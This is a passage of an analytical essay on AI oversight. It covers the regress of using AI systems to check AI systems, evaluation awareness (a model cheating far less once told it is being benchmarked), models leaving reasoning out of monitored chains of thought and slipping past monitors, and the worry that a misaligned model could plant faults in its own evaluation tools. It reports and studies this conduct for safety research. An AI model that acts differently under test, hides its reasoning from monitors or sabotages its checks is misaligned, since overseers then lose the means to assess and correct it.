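Developers already face the beginning of this regress. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the tools used to evaluate them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk from misalignment in its models is low, and includes Claude's review of that argument. A second reader can find real mistakes, whatever its motives. But a misaligned model might deliberately leave a fault in the tools, and its approval of the report would be very little evidence that the argument is sound.

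The regress ends if people reach a check that they can judge for themselves. Relying on aligned values therefore makes sense only if people can assess an AI system's values more easily than the standards it writes. One good reason to hope they can is that a single system could write thousands of standards, so careful work on assessing the system would help people judge all of them.

The main difficulty is that a system with aims of its own may recognise a test and behave differently in it. The hospital's scoring model treats every summary the same way, whether or not anyone will investigate the verdict, so if 300 verdicts picked at random prove correct, that is good evidence about the rest. The same record from a system that can recognise a test might be evidence only of how it behaves in tests.

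A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the chief pharmacist thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is misaligned. An aligned system would pass a certain test 99% of the time. A misaligned one that didn't recognise the test would pass half the time. After a pass, she should lower her estimate to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.99} \approx 5.3\%.$$

If a misaligned system would recognise the test and pass 95% of the time, the same calculation gives 9.6%. She has learned almost nothing.

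A mathematical proof of alignment would avoid this problem, and the impossibility results don't rule out a proof about one particular system. But someone would first have to write a formal statement of what people want. Mathematicians came close to misstating even the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, and a formal statement of human values would be far longer. A mistake anywhere in it could let a misaligned system pass.

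### What the checks found in 2026

Anthropic gives several reasons for thinking its models don't have a severe, hidden misalignment that affects everything they do. It cites its experience with earlier models, what it learned from deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the models in question, and the results of its alignment assessment. It also lists limitations. For example, models might recognise tests more often than the company thinks, and their abilities or inclinations might change suddenly as they grow.

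METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They did not think the report could confidently rule out misalignment. Their review was fairly brief and used only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

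The argument from aligned values depends on people being able to trust AI systems because of their values, even when those systems are very capable. METR gives a different reason for reassurance, which becomes weaker as models improve.

Developers also monitor models in use, often by having another model read their written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that this monitoring is becoming less reliable. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing down any reasoning, and they are better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when told to. They also more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the research behind the announcement, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster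 than they had expected.

These findings have limits. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), points out that the models left things out of their reasoning because the researchers told them to, and that the institute has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. Models also struggled to keep leaving things out over very long stretches of reasoning. Monitors caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

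UK AISI also found that one recent model almost always considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test. A model can suspect this without behaving differently, so it is important to know what the suspicion changes. Anthropic looked inside its model Mythos 5.2 for signs that it regarded a situation as a test and that this influenced a specific choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found such signs in 43% of the records from its automated audits, compared with 32–36% for three other recent models. But cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the choices changed. Noticing a test might have made a model more honest or only more cautious.

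In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put a related model, Fable 5.2, in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat. It took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with an extra line saying that this was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one artificial situation, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, though, a developer who sees a model behave well in an obvious test can't conclude much about what it does elsewhere.

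### Replies to the regress

People could build trust in stages, starting with a system weak enough for them to assess, using it to help assess a slightly stronger one, and continuing from there. Anthropic relies on a similar idea when it appeals to its earlier models. If the steps are small, each system should share most of its concepts with the next, and people could focus on the cases where the two disagree.

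Small errors can still add up. If each step has a 98% chance of preserving alignment, the chance of preserving it through 20 steps is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. That estimate may be too low, because a later system might find and repair a fault in an earlier one, but only if the later system was itself aligned well enough to do so. A sudden jump in ability would also leave the weaker system assessing something it didn't understand, the same problem people had at the start.

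Evidence from inside the model might help, since a model can probably control what it writes more easily than its own activations. Simple probes are starting to be used in practice, though more ambitious methods are still experimental. But a probe for deception needs labelled examples of deception. Researchers can easily produce examples of ordinary lies, but it is much less clear how they would produce examples of an aim that differs slightly from ours, or of one that people have no concept for.

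The same regress arises here. In the audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each record and a judge model scored what the tools found, so people need a reason to trust the judge. But these methods work differently from tests of behaviour, so a system that fooled one kind of check would not automatically fool the other.

The remaining reply is that everyone has to start by trusting something without first justifying that trust. Burge thought people may trust their own memory until they have a reason to doubt it, and one could trust an AI system in the same way. But people now have reasons to doubt AI systems, including the attack in July and the signs that models behave differently in tests.

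It may still be reasonable to trust the model a little if the hospital limits what it can do. The hospital could let category 17 hold back a summary for a pharmacist to read, but never let it release one that the pharmacists' own checks would have stopped. If the model turned out to be misaligned or wrong, staff would waste some time. The hospital could then give the model more to do as its record grew. This arrangement is sensible, but it offers much less than the proposal promised, because the pharmacists still have to do all of their own checking.

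### Interpreting feedback through the evaluator's beliefs

Developers often teach models what people want by asking people to rate the models' behaviour. The ratings depend on what people *think* the model did. In one early experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators rewarded it because it seemed to be grasping the ball.

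In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) suggest treating such a rating as a judgement of the behaviour the evaluator believed had occurred. If we know the evaluator thought the hand had grasped the ball, we can infer from their approval that they want it to grasp the ball.

Suppose an evaluator cares about a fixed set of features, and let $R$ be a list of how much they value each one. For any behaviour $\xi$, let $\lambda(\xi)$ list how strongly each feature is really present, and $\epsilon(\xi)$ how strongly the evaluator believes it is present. Then

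$$\text{true value} = \lambda(\xi) \cdot R, \qquad \text{rating} = \epsilon(\xi) \cdot R.$$

Someone who knows the ratings and the beliefs can try to solve for $R$, and then use the real features to work out the true value of any behaviour.

In Lang and Forré's example, a child called Alice rates four stories. The features are rule-breaking ($r$), a story told out of order ($n$), scariness ($s$) and moral lessons ($m$). Her ratings give four equations:

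$$r + m = -3, \quad n + m = 1, \quad s + m = 0, \quad 3n + 2m = 4.$$

The second and fourth give $n = 2$ and $m = -1$, and the others then give $r = -2$ and $s = 1$. Alice likes stories told out of order and doesn't mind being scared, but she dislikes moral lessons and rule-breaking. Four ratings are enough to predict her opinion of any other story, if these are the features she cares about.

The method can also fail. Suppose an evaluator rates four pieces of computer code for security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity, but doesn't notice a security flaw in one of them. No equation includes the value of a security flaw, so that value could be anything. The ratings fit an evaluator who loves security flaws as well as they fit one who hates them, and a model trained on the wrong interpretation would add flaws on purpose. In general, the remaining ambiguity comes from every change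 to $R$ that would leave all the ratings the same.

Adding another piece of code, with a flaw that the evaluator *does* notice, removes the ambiguity in this example. The evaluator still misjudges the earlier piece, but this does no harm if we know about the mistake. This is encouraging for the chief pharmacist, because she wouldn't have to spot every danger in every summary, only each kind of danger often enough to show how much she minds it.

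However, somebody has to know what the evaluator believes, and Lang and Forré accept that nobody could specify this exactly. They prove that a "covering" model is enough, meaning one that can reproduce every combination of values and ratings that the true model of the evaluator allows. A covering model may leave more ambiguity about the evaluator's values than the true model would, but if it leaves none, it gives the right values. They suggest building one from a large AI model, hoping that a simple linear translation connects the AI's internal features to human ones.

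They haven't tested this, and it would leave people relying on an AI to tell them what they themselves believe. The method also assumes that everything people value is a sum of features they already care about. That is fine if category 17 matters only because it predicts bleeding, but if it is part of a new idea of what is good for patients, how much it matters can't be worked out from the pharmacist's ratings.

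### Whose values, and whose categories

So far this section has relied on the phrase "what people want," but people can want different things. A patient with severe back pain may gladly accept a higher risk of bleeding to keep working, while the hospital may care more about avoiding a lawsuit. A system aligned with one of them could serve the other badly.

Developers can respond by collecting ratings from many groups, or by letting a model give different answers to people with different values. In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) argues that this isn't enough, because an AI system also determines which categories people can use to express their preferences and what counts as evidence. Mushkani calls variety in a system's answers "outcome pluralism". Under "procedural pluralism", the people affected also have a say in the categories, the evidence, how the system combines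 judgements, and later revisions.

One of Mushkani's own projects shows the difference. Participants proposed 634 concepts for judging public spaces, and workshops reduced these to six criteria, including safety, comfort and accessibility. People then compared pairs of images, and the developers used majority votes to turn the comparisons into preferences for training. People favoured the trained model's images more often than the original model's, but many comparisons still came out neutral. A training method that needs a winner and a loser can't record whether a neutral answer meant that the images were equally good, that they left out something important, or that the question had no general answer.

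Mushkani calls the general problem "ontological flattening". A system turns a disputed idea into a fixed category without keeping a record of the dispute or giving the people affected a way to challenge it. Simplification is acceptable if its scope is limited, the reasons and the dissent are documented, and people can appeal. The project illustrates the problem well, but it doesn't show that giving people authority over categories produces better systems.

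Even so, the case for pluralism about categories is strong. Suppose a system measures harm by counting hospital admissions. It would miss patients who bruise badly and stop leaving the house but never go to hospital. Asking more people how much they mind admissions wouldn't fix this, so somebody has to be able to say that the system is counting the wrong thing.

Evidence is more complicated. Patients can reasonably insist that the hospital take their own reports of symptoms seriously, and they may know things the pharmacists have missed. But whether ibuprofen causes bleeding doesn't depend on who is asking, so a family that trusts an oracle shouldn't get a different answer. A fair rule would let anyone propose a new kind of evidence, but require it to predict something all sides can observe. People would still need a fair way to decide how much weight each kind of evidence should get, and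 a way to reopen that decision.

People can't challenge a category they can't understand, which is a reason to want intelligible standards even from an AI system that is accurate and has aligned values.

### A system that wants people to understand its work

An aligned system might share that reason, and would then want people to be able to assess its work and see this as part of doing the work well. Given two standards of similar accuracy, it would choose the one that pharmacists could read. If it needed category 17, it would look for a description of the category, find out whether pharmacists could use that description to sort summaries, and tell them where the description failed. Training for legibility rewards answers that a weaker verifier can check. A system that valued being understood would also try to be understood in situations its training didn't cover.

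AI companies' published principles include at least part of this idea. Claude's Constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, calls for consistent behaviour "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed" (quoted by cheema). If models did this, tests would be much better evidence. However, the line is about keeping Claude itself open to assessment, and a model could follow it perfectly while writing standards that nobody could read. The experiment with Fable 5.2 also suggests that a company can publish an aim without getting its model to adopt it fully.

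Under this mixed proposal, people can check each readable standard the system writes, so less depends on whether they were right about its values than if they simply trusted it. If its standards become obscure, people have a warning that something has changed. But a misaligned system could write clearly too. It might produce a clear checklist that leaves out kidney function, and pharmacists who trusted its intentions might not read the list carefully enough to notice.

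The two aims can also conflict. Suppose that category 17 would prevent bleeding but no description makes it understandable. A system that wants patients to be safe and also wants to be understood would have reasons both to use the category and to avoid it. It could leave the choice to the chief pharmacist, telling her how many bleeds the category should prevent and what it can't explain. She could decide without understanding category 17, but she would first want to check the number against the hospital's own records.
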